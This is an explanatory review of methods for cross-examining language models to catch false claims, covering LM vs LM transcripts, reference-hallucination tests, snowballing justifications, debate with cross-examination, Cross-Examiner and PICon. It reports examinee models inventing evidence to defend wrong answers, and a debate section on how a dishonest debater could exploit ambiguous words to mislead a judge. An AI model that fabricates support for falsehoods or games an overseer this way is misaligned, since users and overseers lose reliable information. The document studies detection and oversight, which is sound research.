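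Part of this difference follows from what counts as a wrong answer. In the researchers' example, an examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, then said eight again when asked how many it has. Any examinee that stands by a false claim when asked about it directly gives a wrong answer. So the 80% is partly due to examiners being more likely to accept a claim that the examinee repeats.

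In about 20% of the examinations that ended with a false claim accepted, the examinee had answered every question correctly. Either the questions did not address the error or the examiner missed what the answers implied. In 55% of the examinations that ended with a true claim rejected, the examinee had made no mistake in the claim or in its answers. These rejections were the examiner's mistakes, except for any that came from the rule that counts an unclear verdict as a rejection. The researchers do not say how many did.

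These percentages are probably based on few cases. The paper does not divide the 48 wrong verdicts into accepted false claims and rejected true ones. If the split was even, the 45% comes from 24 transcripts and has a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

### True claims rejected after a false answer

The paper prints eight transcripts in full, four with each examiner. The four with GPT-3 have only two questions each, far fewer than its average, so they are simpler than most.

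In one examination, GPT-3 claimed that Cristiano Ronaldo joined Manchester United in 2003, which is true. As examiner, it asked which club Ronaldo joined in 2003, and as examinee it answered Sporting CP. Ronaldo had been at Sporting since 1997 and left that summer. The examiner asked for proof. The examinee replied that official documents released by Sporting confirmed the transfer, as did news articles and interviews from the time. The examiner concluded that the claim was false and that Ronaldo "actually joined Sporting CP in 2003".

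The examinee caused this failure by giving a false answer and then inventing evidence for it, but the examiner also handled the answer badly. A footballer can join two clubs in one year, so the claim and the answer do not strictly contradict each other. The examiner could have asked whether Ronaldo joined any other club in 2003. In another transcript, GPT-3 asked a similar question, whether Eritrea recognises any capital other than Asmara. The examiner could also have asked where Ronaldo played in 2002. The answer "Sporting" would have cast doubt on the examinee's statement that he joined that club in 2003.

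GPT-3's examination of a claim about Igor Stravinsky began in almost the same way and ended with the right verdict. The examinee had called Stravinsky a Croatian composer born in Zagreb. When the examiner asked where he was born, the examinee correctly answered Oranienbaum, Russia. The examiner then asked about his parents' nationality, and rejected the claim after the examinee answered that both were Russian.

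In both cases the examinee's answer to a rephrased question differed from its original claim, and the examiner treated the answer as correct. The answer was right about Stravinsky but wrong about Ronaldo. Trusting the later statement works only if an examinee that changes its answer is usually correcting an error, and Cohen and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

The follow-up questions also differed. When the examiner asked about Stravinsky's parents, it got a new fact, which fitted a Russian birthplace better than a Croatian one and cast doubt on the word "Croatian" in the claim. When it asked for proof that Ronaldo had joined Sporting, it only let the examinee repeat itself at greater length. The question about the parents was different from the one before it, but the answer was still not fully independent because the examinee could see its earlier answer.

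The Ronaldo case also provides evidence on whether examiners use the answers at all, a question the researchers left open. The same model made the true claim and then rejected it, and its verdict repeated the false answer. The simplest explanation is that the answers changed its verdict. The instruction for the verdict encourages this by calling for a conclusion "based on the interviewee's answers to your questions". An examiner that follows this instruction may ignore its own correct knowledge.

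GPT-3 made a similar mistake about the United States Capitol. It correctly claimed that the Statue of Freedom stands on top of the building. When the examiner asked what the "actual figure" on top was, the examinee described a bronze statue of the Roman goddess Freedom, 19 feet 6 inches tall. The material and height match the Architect of the Capitol's *Statue of Freedom* page, and the answer supports the claim. The examiner then asked whether people know the figure as the Statue of Freedom, and the examinee said no and called it the Statue of Liberty.

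The examiner rejected the claim because it judged the figure to be a statue of Freedom but not "the Statue of Freedom", a distinction that does not exist. The examinee supplied the false denial, but the examiner could have noticed the error because the Statue of Liberty stands in New York Harbor. The examiner's verdict repeated the denial and omitted the Statue of Liberty.

The form of the question may have contributed. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a study of models that check their own answers, gives examples in which a model answers an open question correctly but gets the yes-or-no version wrong because it tends to agree with what the question states. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that answers in English leaned towards "no" across several models and tasks, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. It found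 no clear pattern in German or Polish.

GPT-3's answer about the statue fits the second finding, but a single answer can't show that a general bias caused it. The two studies found opposite biases, but both give an examiner reason to prefer open questions, such as "What is the statue's name?", which would not have offered the examinee an answer to accept or deny.

### Contradictions that the examiner missed

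ChatGPT's failure on the octahedron is different because the claim was false and the examiner accepted it. The examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, or corners, but a regular octahedron has six. Under questioning, the examinee correctly said that the shape has eight triangular faces and 12 edges. But it repeated that there are eight vertices and added that three edges meet at each one, when the correct number is four.

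Euler's formula shows that these numbers cannot all be right. For any convex solid with flat faces, the number of vertices V, edges E and faces F must satisfy

V − E + F = 2

The examinee's numbers give 8 − 12 + 8 = 4. With the correct number of vertices, the result is 6 − 12 + 8 = 2.

Simpler checks would not have found the problem. Twelve edges have 24 ends, so if three edges meet at each vertex, there are eight vertices, as the examinee said. Eight triangles have 24 sides, and two triangles share each edge, so there are 12 edges, which also agrees. The numbers would be right for two separate tetrahedra, each with four faces, six edges and four vertices. An examiner that did not think of Euler's formula could reasonably have found the counts consistent.

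The problem in the last answer was easier for the examiner to notice. The examiner had asked whether all the vertices are the same distance from the centre. They are, but the examinee said no, and explained that some vertices are at the corners and others at the centre of each face. An octahedron has eight faces, so a vertex at the centre of each would account for all eight claimed vertices and leave none for the corners. The examinee had also just said that three edges meet at every vertex, but no edges meet in the middle of a face. The question was good, and the answer conflicted with the others, but the examiner asked no follow-up question and declared the claim correct.

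This examination failed because the examinee gave false answers and the examiner overlooked contradictions that it could have found without knowing how many vertices an octahedron has. Cohen and colleagues suggest that when cross-examination fails, the examinee may have learned a large set of false facts that agree with one another. That does not explain this failure, since the examinee's answers contradicted one another, but it may explain others, and later studies tested the idea of stable false answers directly.

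Newer models vary widely in how well they notice contradictions. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave ten models sets of contradictory statements about the positions of fictional places. The models had to work out how two of the places were related or point out that the statements were inconsistent. Across 380 tests, GPT-4o noticed the inconsistency 15% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 58%, o1-mini 91% and o4-mini 99%. The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

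Smaller open models still do badly at this. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested whether models would notice that a set of premises was contradictory instead of answering true or false as usual. All five small models trained mainly to follow instructions scored zero, as did the larger Gemma 3 27B, and Mistral Small 3.2 scored 0.3%. Reasoning models did better. In the first contradiction test, gpt-oss-20b succeeded 72.5% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 14B 52.5% and Phi-4-reasoning-plus 47.5%. Some models that could follow long chains of premises and ignore irrelevant ones still failed when the premises conflicted.

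These tests are easier than the octahedron in one respect, because the prompt contains all the contradictory statements and no outside formula is needed. They suggest that a good reasoning model would be much less likely than ChatGPT in 2023 to overlook the vertices at the centres of the faces. A small model that is cheap enough to examine every claim might still overlook them.

How the examiner receives the answers also matters. *VISTA* (2025), which checks conversations claim by claim, was tested on dialogues in which a model contradicts something it said earlier. Giving the checking model the full dialogue greatly improved its results, mainly because it found contradictions it had previously missed. Even one strong model gained 61 points of F1. A running list of the claims made so far also helped most models, especially the weaker ones. The LM vs LM examiner had the whole transcript but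 no such list. Listing the octahedron's faces, edges and vertices might have made the conflict easier to see.

### True answers and a disputed verdict

ChatGPT claimed that the Irish songwriter Ben Findon wrote the pop song "I'm in the Mood for Dancing". When the examiner asked for the listed songwriters, ChatGPT correctly named Findon, Mike Myers and Robert Puzey. The examiner asked twice for sources that credit Findon, and ChatGPT listed several, including music databases, licensing agencies and album notes. None of these answers gave false information about who wrote the song, but the examiner rejected the claim because Findon was only one of the writers.

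Whether this was a mistake depends on what "written by Ben Findon" means. If it means that he helped write the song, the claim is true and the examiner alone was at fault. If it means that he wrote the song by himself, the examiner was right. Cohen and colleagues relabeled this claim after the preprint, which changed the examiner's verdict from a mistake to a success.

ChatGPT did not apply the stricter reading consistently. In another examination, the claim was that "the producer of *Precious* was Lee Daniels". The examinee listed six producers, including Daniels, and the examiner accepted the claim. This was the right verdict, since the claim counted as correct. But "the producer" suggests a single person even more strongly than "written by" does, so to be consistent, an examiner that rejected the claim about Findon should have rejected this one too. The examiner also missed an error in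 the examinee's answers, which said that Daniels had won the Academy Award for Best Picture for the film. *The Hurt Locker* won it that year.

The examiner also ignored a better reason to doubt the claim about Findon. The claim described him as Irish, but the examinee said he was British when asked about his nationality. Someone from Northern Ireland can be both, so a follow-up question could have settled whether the two descriptions conflicted. The examiner instead used its only follow-up to ask for more sources on Findon's songwriting credit, which nobody had disputed.

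## Questioning a model about references it may have invented

The examinees in LM vs LM always answered with their claim in view. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had models list books and articles on computer science, many of which did not exist, and then questioned each model about its own titles in new conversations, without the original list in view. They chose references because a search can usually show whether a title is real, and compared them to the fruit fly in biology, a simple case to study before harder ones.

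The experiment is simpler than a full cross-examination because the questions had fixed wordings and no follow-ups. But it introduced a method in which the examinee answers without seeing its earlier output, and later work on cross-examination has to accept or reject that method.

### Direct and indirect questions

Agrawal and colleagues used three wordings of a direct question about whether a reference exists. The first contained only the question, the second added that a language model had produced the reference, and the third also gave other references for comparison. The model answered each wording ten times, and the score was the share of "yes" answers.

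An indirect question asks for a detail that a model familiar with the work should know, in this case the authors' names. The model answered three times. Because ordinary text matching had proved inaccurate at comparing names, the researchers had the same model compare the lists in pairs and estimate their overlap from 0 to 100%. They averaged these estimates to get the score, counting any reply that was not a list of authors as no overlap.

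The idea came from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask them open questions. If the model gave all three author lists in one conversation, it could copy the first into the other two, and their agreement would be weak evidence that the paper exists. Open questions also make it less likely that answers agree by chance. Suppose a model with no knowledge of a title says "yes, it exists" 80% of the time. Two of its answers will agree 68% of the time. If it has to guess among 50 equally plausible groups of authors, two answers will agree only 2% of the time.

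The paper illustrates the method with the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". A model answers "yes" when asked whether it exists, but the illustrations show three different answers about who wrote it:

- Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai
- Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff
- Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov and Omri Weinstein

No name appears twice, so all three pairs have an overlap of 0% and the title scores 0%, which marks it as invented. However, Rao and Yehudayoff did write a textbook called *Communication Complexity and Applications*. If the model had named them in two of the three answers, one pair would have matched completely and the invented title would have scored 33%. Naming them in all three would have raised the score to 100%.

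GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. When asked three times who wrote it, GPT-4 always named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Asking in separate conversations cannot prevent these matching answers, because each question has to include the title, and the model can guess the authors from the title.

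The opposite error occurs when a model cites a real work but cannot name its authors. ChatGPT listed *Statistical Inference: An Integrated Approach*, which exists, but its answers about who wrote it had no names in common.

### Results for the models of 2023

The researchers picked 200 topics at random from a standard classification of computer science and asked each model for five titles per topic. They counted a title as real if an exact search on Bing found it. Four experts each labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each expert's labels matched the Bing results for at least 99.

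| Model | Invented titles | More accurate questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.8% | About equal |
| ChatGPT | 59.6% | Indirect |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.2% | Indirect |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.3% | Direct |
| GPT-3 | 73.6% | Indirect |
| Llama 2 13B | 76.7% | Direct |

All six models are now obsolete, so these rates are only of historical interest. On GPT-4, the indirect questions had an AUROC of 87.8% and the simplest direct question 88.7%. Combining the two kinds of question gave the best results for every model. Neither kind worked well on GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models, and the results were worst for the smallest. A model that can correctly name few authors gives inconsistent author lists for real works as well as invented ones.

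The paper's appendix allows a rough estimate of how many references a user would lose by filtering, which an AUROC does not show. It gives the indirect scores of 30 invented and 30 real titles from GPT-4, chosen at random. Rejecting every title that scored below 50% would have removed 27 of the invented titles and 9 of the real ones. At GPT-4's rate of invention, this would cut a list of 1,000 titles to about 419 and raise the share of real ones from 53% to 89%. For ChatGPT, the same cut-off would have removed 29 of 30 invented titles but also 13 of 30 real ones. Because the samples are so small, most of these rates could be off by 10 percentage points or more.

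The labels also contain at least one apparent mistake. Bing found no match for *Intellectual Property Law and Policy in the Digital Economy*, so it counted as invented, but the researchers found an identical title when they searched manually.

### Invented references in 2025 and 2026

Newer models still invent references, but at very different rates. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 citations from ten models and looked for them in three scholarly databases. The share without a confirmed match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures include many real papers cited with garbled details, and the range fell to between 9.3% and 23.8% when Naser also accepted looser matches. A model with web search checked 75 of the looser matches and confirmed 71 as real, so the lower range is probably closer to the true rate of invention.

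Naser gave the models each request three times instead of questioning them about their citations. Only 28.6% of the citations that a model produced in one run had a confirmed match, compared with 88.9% of those it produced in two or three. This supports the assumption behind the author questions that invented details vary more than remembered ones. But rejecting every citation that appeared only once would also reject the 28.6% that were real.

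In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive default ChatGPT models. The GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their case citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The researchers also identified more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations. An audit described in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that the share of papers with invented references at three language-processing conferences rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

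Current detection tools mostly look references up. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) calls this the natural design, as opposed to "asking a model what it believes", and Agrawal and colleagues had already conceded that an index would be more accurate. Liu and colleagues measured the benefit with a benchmark of 1,300 legal excerpts, released in June 2026. Most of the excerpts come from real briefs in which the researchers planted errors such as invented cases, wrong page numbers and altered quotations. Without any tools, GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors, and 36.9% of the passages it flagged contained errors. With a legal database and web search, those figures rose to 84.4% and 40.8%. Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found fewer errors, 62.8%, but 76.1% of its flags were right.

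Lookups can fail because no index is complete. The test included 132 genuine citations that lookups in a free legal database did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as errors, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. Questioning is therefore most useful for facts that no accessible index covers, and for those facts it still matters whether the examinee sees its earlier claim.

### Wrong answers defended with further falsehoods

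Agrawal and colleagues did not also ask their questions in a shared conversation, so their results cannot show how much separating the conversations helped. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), a study of how models justify their mistakes, provides more direct evidence. Zhang, Press and colleagues, a different group from the one behind SAC3, put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The questions asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities.

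The models usually began with "yes" or "no" and then explained why. When the first word was wrong, the explanation contained a false statement to support it. For example, GPT-4 answered that a New Hampshire senator had attended the University of Pennsylvania, and named John P. Hale. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether Hale had attended that university, GPT-4 said no and correctly named Bowdoin College. The researchers call this snowballing, because one error leads to others that the model would not otherwise make.

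The table shows how often each model rejected its own false justification in a new conversation. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Questions | Wrong answers out of 500 | False justifications rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Flights | 410 | 396 (97%) |
| | Prime numbers | 339 | 125 (37%) |
| | Senators | 153 | 98 (64%) |
| GPT-4 | Flights | 442 | 417 (94%) |
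| | Prime numbers | 374 | 346 (93%) |
| | Senators | 435 | 323 (74%) |

The paper reports averages of 67% for ChatGPT and 87% for GPT-4. The ChatGPT average is about a point too high, because the paper prints 68.6% for ChatGPT on senators, but its own counts give 64%.

These figures probably overstate how well separate questions work in general. For the flights and prime numbers, the right answer to the second question was always "no", so a model that answered "no" every time would have scored 100%. The researchers did not ask the same kind of question about true justifications, so the results don't show how often the models would have wrongly rejected them. The flight questions also supplied the full list of flights, so they tested reading rather than memory. The senator questions are closest to an ordinary factual examination, and on these both models confirmed a quarter or more of their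 false statements when asked separately. For instance, GPT-4 falsely wrote that Senator Willis Smith had attended Dartmouth College, and repeated this in answer to the separate question.

Telling the models to think step by step before answering cut the average error rate from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. Most of the original errors therefore came from answering before reasoning, so reasoning models should make fewer of them. But 58 false justifications remained, and GPT-4 still rejected 55 of them when shown them in isolation.

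### Hiding the earlier answer

Snowballing shows that a model can contradict its earlier statement once that statement is out of view, but it does not isolate the effect of hiding the statement. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) isolated that effect in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model and let it answer again, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx".

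Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. It never changed a visible answer when the advice agreed with it or was blank. Some of the changes in the hidden condition were random variation between answers, but a cross-examiner looks for this variation, and showing Gemma its first answer suppressed it.

The rates of 13.1% and 32.5% combine right and wrong first answers, so they do not show whether hiding the answer makes a contradiction better evidence of an error.

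In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) give some evidence that a model corrects its errors better when it can't see its original answer while checking it. They had Llama 65B list people of a given profession born in a given city, write questions to check the list, answer them and revise the list. The final lists averaged 0.41 right names and 0.98 wrong ones when the model could see its original list while answering, and 0.38 right and 0.68 wrong when it could not. Hiding the list removed nearly a third of the remaining wrong names but few of the right ones. The test had only 56 questions, but results were also better with the list hidden on a harder set of 55.

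The researchers also tried putting each checking question in its own conversation, so that the model could not see its other checking answers either. With this method, 32% of the names were right, compared with 36% when the model answered the questions together without seeing the original list. On the harder set, the shares were 22% and 21%, respectively. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from hiding the original claim, and isolating the questions added little.

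Newer training methods use the same principle. In *Do I Really Know?* (2026), the training examples contain an initial answer and a checking question, and the model answers the question without access to the initial answer.

### Cross-examination in debate theory

Separate questioning also has a formal role in debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems on tasks that are too long or difficult for people to check directly. Two models argue against each other, and a judge with much less time or ability decides between them. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano added cross-examination to this scheme in 2020, partly to stop a dishonest debater from exploiting ambiguous words.

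Suppose a debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, arguing that there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. Both smaller counts are correct if "between" includes 5, but adding them counts 5 twice. If the opponent attacks one of them, the debater can choose whichever meaning of "between" makes it true.

In Barnes and Christiano's proposal, the opponent can ask an earlier copy of the debater what the word means. The copy has no information about which statement is under attack, so it cannot adapt its definition to defend that statement. If both ranges include 5, the two statements do not add up to five primes, and if only one range includes it, the other statement is false. If copies give different definitions, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

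Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) formally define debate with cross-examination in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Both debaters and the judge, called the verifier, can question independent copies of either debater, and the copies cannot communicate. The verifier can read selected parts of the debate instead of all of it. Brown-Cohen et al. note that an easy way to get an independent copy of a language model is to question the same model after removing the earlier messages from its context.

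The definition lets them prove a stronger result about how little the verifier has to do. Suppose that a computation takes T steps and uses an amount of memory S, and that each question to a human judge has length l. In their protocols, the verifier's work grows no faster than

S × log T without cross-examination

l × log T with cross-examination

The memory S can be very large in a long computation, but the second expression does not include it. One debater writes out the whole computation, the other marks a step as wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. In both protocols, the number of questions that need human judgement stays constant, however long the computation is.

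This guarantee does not carry over to factual questions. It relies on an opponent that can locate the mistake and on a verifier that can check a single step. An examiner with no reference text may be unable to do either. Independent copies of a model also have the same training, so they may all repeat a falsehood the model has learned.

### Shared or separate conversations

A shared conversation lets the examiner ask about the examinee's earlier answers, for example what it meant by calling Ben Findon first Irish and then British. In a separate conversation, the examinee would not have those answers in its context, so it could not clarify an ambiguous claim or resolve an apparent contradiction. The examiner might then reject more true claims.

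Asking each question in a separate conversation keeps the earlier claim from influencing the answer, but each question then has to make sense on its own. The examiner can still read all the answers and use them to choose its next question. Asking where Ronaldo played in 2002, for example, would work just as well in a new conversation. Questions also need wording that doesn't repeat the claim, such as asking where Hale studied rather than whether he attended the University of Pennsylvania.

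The earlier copies that Barnes and Christiano proposed are a compromise. Such a copy has seen the claim but none of the later challenges, so it can explain what the claim meant without adapting its explanation to them. But Gemma's behaviour suggests that an examinee may repeat a claim just because it has seen it.

An examiner could also use both kinds of conversation, starting with separate ones to collect facts that the claim has not influenced. If the answers conflicted, it could then show the examinee those answers and the claim, and ask whether they could all be true. Showing the claim first and collecting the facts later in the same conversation would lose the benefit, because the examinee would already have its claim in context when it supplied the facts.

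## Examiners that plan their questions: Cross-Examiner and PICon

Cohen and colleagues told their examiners only to verify or disprove the claim, and many of the resulting questions merely rephrased it. Two later systems give the examiner a procedure for choosing questions. In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) derive yes-or-no questions from a model's explanation of its answer and work out beforehand which replies the model must give to be consistent. In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) question simulated people about one named detail after another. (This is not the group behind *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*.)

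### How Cross-Examiner builds a question

The examinee first answers a multiple-choice question and explains its choice. Cross-Examiner then breaks both the question and the explanation into triples of subject, predicate and object. For example, the sentence "the Sikh person was giving information" becomes [Sikh person, was, giving information]. This step uses either a language model or OpenIE, an older extraction program from Stanford.

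The system next searches the triples for four patterns that should indicate statements worth questioning. It prefers patterns that link two triples over those that use only one. A language model writes the question, while the pattern and any negation in the triples determine the required answer. Finally, the system compares the examinee's reply with that answer.

The paper's main example is a charity dinner where a Jewish person was donating items for auction and a Sikh person was handing out flyers about their cause. The question is "Who is giving?" The examinee wrote that the Jewish person was giving items and the Sikh person was giving information, and then chose the Sikh person. The table lists the four patterns in order of priority.

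| Pattern | Triples it uses | Question | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | One from the question about an answer option, and one from the explanation that starts where it ends | Does donating items mean that the Jewish person is giving? | Yes |
| Branch | One from the question and one from the explanation, both about the same answer option | Is the Sikh person handing out flyers the same as the Sikh person giving information? | Yes |
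| Explanation statement | One from the explanation | Is donating items giving? | No |
| Question statement | One from the question | Is a Sikh person who was handing out flyers giving? | Yes |

Two of these required answers conflict. The examinee must say that donating items implies giving when it answers the path question, but deny this when it answers the explanation-statement question. The "no" fits the examinee's final choice of the Sikh person, but not its explanation, in which donating counts as giving. Villa and colleagues told their human raters to follow the explanation when it conflicts with the final choice. By that rule, the required answer to the explanation-statement question should be "yes".

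The examinee's response was already inconsistent before any follow-up question, because its explanation gave no reason to prefer the Sikh person. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot detect a mismatch between an explanation and the final answer.

The answer required for consistency can also be false. In an example from the raters' instructions, a model is told that a woman likes to swim and concludes that she is a fish. When asked whether liking to swim implies that she is a fish, the model must answer "yes" to be consistent. A truthful "no" would expose the mistake, but a model that really accepted the inference would answer "yes" and pass.

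### How people rated the questions

Villa and colleagues took 20 starting questions from BBQ, a collection designed to reveal social bias, and had Flan-UL2, a Google model from 2023, answer them and explain its answers. Eight people rated the follow-up questions, with three raters for each question. A question earned one point for being coherent English, a second for having a yes-or-no answer, a third if it could reveal a contradiction with the explanation, and a fourth if its required answer was right. The researchers counted a question as top-scoring if at least two of its three raters gave it four points.

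For comparison, they had a language model write the questions and required answers without any triples. This imitated the method of Chen, Zhong and colleagues in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which judges an explanation by whether a reader can use it to predict the model's answers to new questions. A question cannot test an explanation that gives the reader no basis for predicting the answer.

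| | Best Cross-Examiner version | Best version with a language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 40 | 60 |
| Top score | 45.0% | 38.3% |
| No usable output | 30.0% | 6.7% |
| Lower scores | 25.0% | 55.0% |

The best Cross-Examiner version wrote two questions for each of the 20 explanations, 40 in all, and the best version using a language model alone wrote three for each, 60 in all. The language model alone produced more top-scoring questions (23 against 18) but also more poor ones (33 against 10). Most of its 33 poor questions were well-formed yes-or-no questions whose answers could not have contradicted the explanation.

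Villa and colleagues argue that failures matter less than poor questions, because software can easily detect a missing question and skip it. Excluding failures, 64% of Cross-Examiner's questions earned the top score, compared with 41% for the language model alone. This result supports the system better than the gap between 45.0% and 38.3%, which has a margin of error of about 20 points.

Even the larger gap may be partly luck, because the researchers chose the best of up to 18 Cross-Examiner versions and the best of nine language-model versions using the same 20 explanations on which they report the results. The averages over all versions avoid that problem and still favour Cross-Examiner, which got top scores on about 31% of attempts, compared with 20% for the language-model versions.

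The language model may also have been at a disadvantage because one of the three worked examples in its instructions contradicts itself. According to the example's explanation, retaking classes suggests that a student struggled academically, but the required answer to whether it suggests this is "no". A model that learned from this example could lose the fourth point on otherwise good questions.

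Cross-Examiner's average failure rate rose from 27.5% when it was asked for one question per explanation to 52.2% when it was asked for three, presumably because a short explanation contains few usable patterns. Quality improved with the number of sentences in the explanation, although no explanation had more than four.

Villa and colleagues tested only the questions. They do not report how often Flan-UL2's replies differed from the required answers, or whether such differences helped anyone spot a wrong answer. BBQ would also be poorly suited to finding factual errors, because it asks about imaginary people, such as which of two dinner guests was generous, and nobody can look up the answers.

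### How PICon questions a simulated person

PICon tests persona agents, which are language models playing a particular person. Researchers use them in place of human participants in surveys, medical training and product design. When such an agent contradicts itself about its job or marriage, there is usually no true answer for the examiner to find, because the biography is invented. Some of the tested agents imitate real people, but PICon does not check their statements about themselves against those people's lives.

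Kim and colleagues based PICon on a declassified 1954 CIA report about how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. Interrogators asked connected questions about a suspect's life, confronted the suspect with outside facts, and had the suspect recount the same events repeatedly. PICon divides this work among three models. GPT-5 asks the questions, GPT-5.1 extracts names and claims that a web search could check, and Gemini 2.5 Flash evaluates the transcript.

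An interview starts with ten questions about details such as birth year, children and occupation. Forty chained questions follow, each based on the previous answer, and then the first ten are repeated. If the examinee mentions a job, the questioner asks for the employer, then the job title, the manager's name, the location of the desk and the route to work. It changes the subject after five or more questions, or after two replies of "I don't know", and later rephrases questions about earlier answers. It is instructed not to reveal that it has noticed a contradiction.

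In the paper's illustration, an examinee presents itself as a full-time professor at Berkeley. The questioner asks for the exact code of a course the examinee taught last semester, and the examinee answers "CS 161". A search finds a computer security course with that code, and the examinee confirms that it meant this course. When the questioner asks whether the position is full-time, the examinee replies that it is part-time.

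Chains can also produce contradictions that appear only when three or more statements are combined. One examinee named its spouse, later said a person of that name had died in 2004, and then gave 2018 as the date on its marriage certificate. Any two of these statements could be true together, because the examinee could have married twice, but all three could not be. An evaluator that compares replies only in pairs would miss this, so PICon's evaluator compares each reply with everything before it.

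### What PICon measured

The evaluator gives three scores. The internal score combines the share of replies that give a real answer with the share that do not contradict earlier ones. The external score combines the share of turns that produced something searchable with the share of confirmed claims that the search did not refute. Both use the harmonic mean, so an examinee cannot score well by refusing to answer. The retest score is the share of opening questions that got the same answer the second time.

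Kim and colleagues interviewed ten personas from each of eight groups and put 63 real people through the same procedure. All figures are averages in percent.

| Group | Real answers | Replies without a contradiction | Internal score | External score | Retest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 86 | 94 | 90 | 66 | 94 |
| Nemotron | 71 | 97 | 81 | 60 | 93 |
| Human Simulacra | 74 | 88 | 79 | 63 | 83 |
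| Character.ai | 81 | 75 | 77 | 71 | 46 |
| DeepPersona | 62 | 98 | 76 | 43 | 89 |
| Li and colleagues' personas | 60 | 97 | 73 | 59 | 98 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 38 | 98 | 53 | 26 | 95 |
| Consistent LLM | 20 | 96 | 31 | 30 | 14 |
| OpenCharacter | 11 | 54 | 16 | 15 | 14 |

Real people had the best combined result, and Kim and colleagues conclude that no persona agent yet matches a human's consistency. But five of the eight simulated groups did better than real people on contradictions, the measure most relevant to cross-examination. Real people contradicted themselves in about 6% of their replies, or roughly three times in a 50-question interview, compared with 2% to 4% for those five groups. An examiner that looked only for contradictions would therefore have rated those groups more believable than the real people.

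This is partly because an examinee that avoids a question cannot contradict itself in its reply. Counting only real answers raises the human rate to about 7% and the rate for Consistent LLM to about 20%. Four groups still have lower rates than humans, at roughly 3% to 5%. All four worked from written profiles, which probably helped them stay consistent, while people had to rely on memory. Some of the human contradictions may also be the evaluator's mistakes, or slips by participants writing in a second language.

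If sincere people contradict themselves about their own lives three times in 50 questions, a model questioned at that length about a true claim will probably contradict itself too. An examiner that rejected every claim after a single contradiction would reject many true ones.

The external score is closer to fact-checking, but its verdicts come from a web search. In one case, an examinee described a master's programme at a real business school, and the search showed that the school does not offer it. The questions helped by eliciting specific names to look up. An examinee can also avoid being refuted by denying that the search result is about the thing it mentioned. OpenCharacter's personas rejected 77% of the extracted claims in this way, compared with 18% for real people.

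Repeating the opening questions in a new conversation gave different results from repeating them in the same one. Li and colleagues' personas gave matching answers 98% of the time in the same conversation, where they could see their earlier replies, but 82% of the time in a new one. For Twin-2K-500, agreement fell from 95% to 79%. Some of the apparent stability in these groups therefore came from having the earlier answers in context. OpenCharacter's agreement rose from 14% to 59% in a new conversation, so a long conversation can also make an examinee less stable.

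### Whether the chains themselves exposed more

Kim and colleagues argue that chained questions expose inconsistencies that independent questions miss. They did not ask the same personas independent questions, so the scores cannot confirm this. They note that Consistent LLM and OpenCharacter looked highly consistent in earlier studies but did badly in theirs. However, 96% of Consistent LLM's replies in PICon were also free of contradictions, and its low internal score comes from replies that did not answer the question.

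The experiment that came closest to testing the questioning strategy kept each interview on one topic, such as education or current work. It used eight personas, one from each group, and their average internal score fell from 69% to between 59% and 64%, depending on the topic. The Character.ai persona dropped from 75% to as low as 49%. The Twin-2K-500 persona fell from 63% to 11% on its field of work but rose to 88% on education, where its profile probably contained more detail. This sample is too small for firm conclusions, but the results suggest that deep questioning partly measures how much material the examinee has to draw on.

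### Gains and losses compared with free questioning

Cross-Examiner's main gain is that the verdict on each question needs almost no judgement. The examiner has a required answer, so it only has to check whether the reply is "yes" or "no". In LM vs LM, by contrast, the examiner did not flag the false claim that an octahedron has a vertex at the centre of each face.

That simplicity depends on the required answers being right. Raha, Christophe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Examination Framework* for a method that compares two texts by using each to answer questions. A model wrote questions and answers about a document, then answered the questions again with the document in view. It again answered "yes" to 99.4% of the questions meant to have that answer, but found only 22.3% of those meant to be unanswerable to be so. The researchers therefore used only "yes" questions. This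 works for comparing texts, but an examinee that agreed with everything would pass such an examination. It would also give the required answer to three of the four charity dinner questions.

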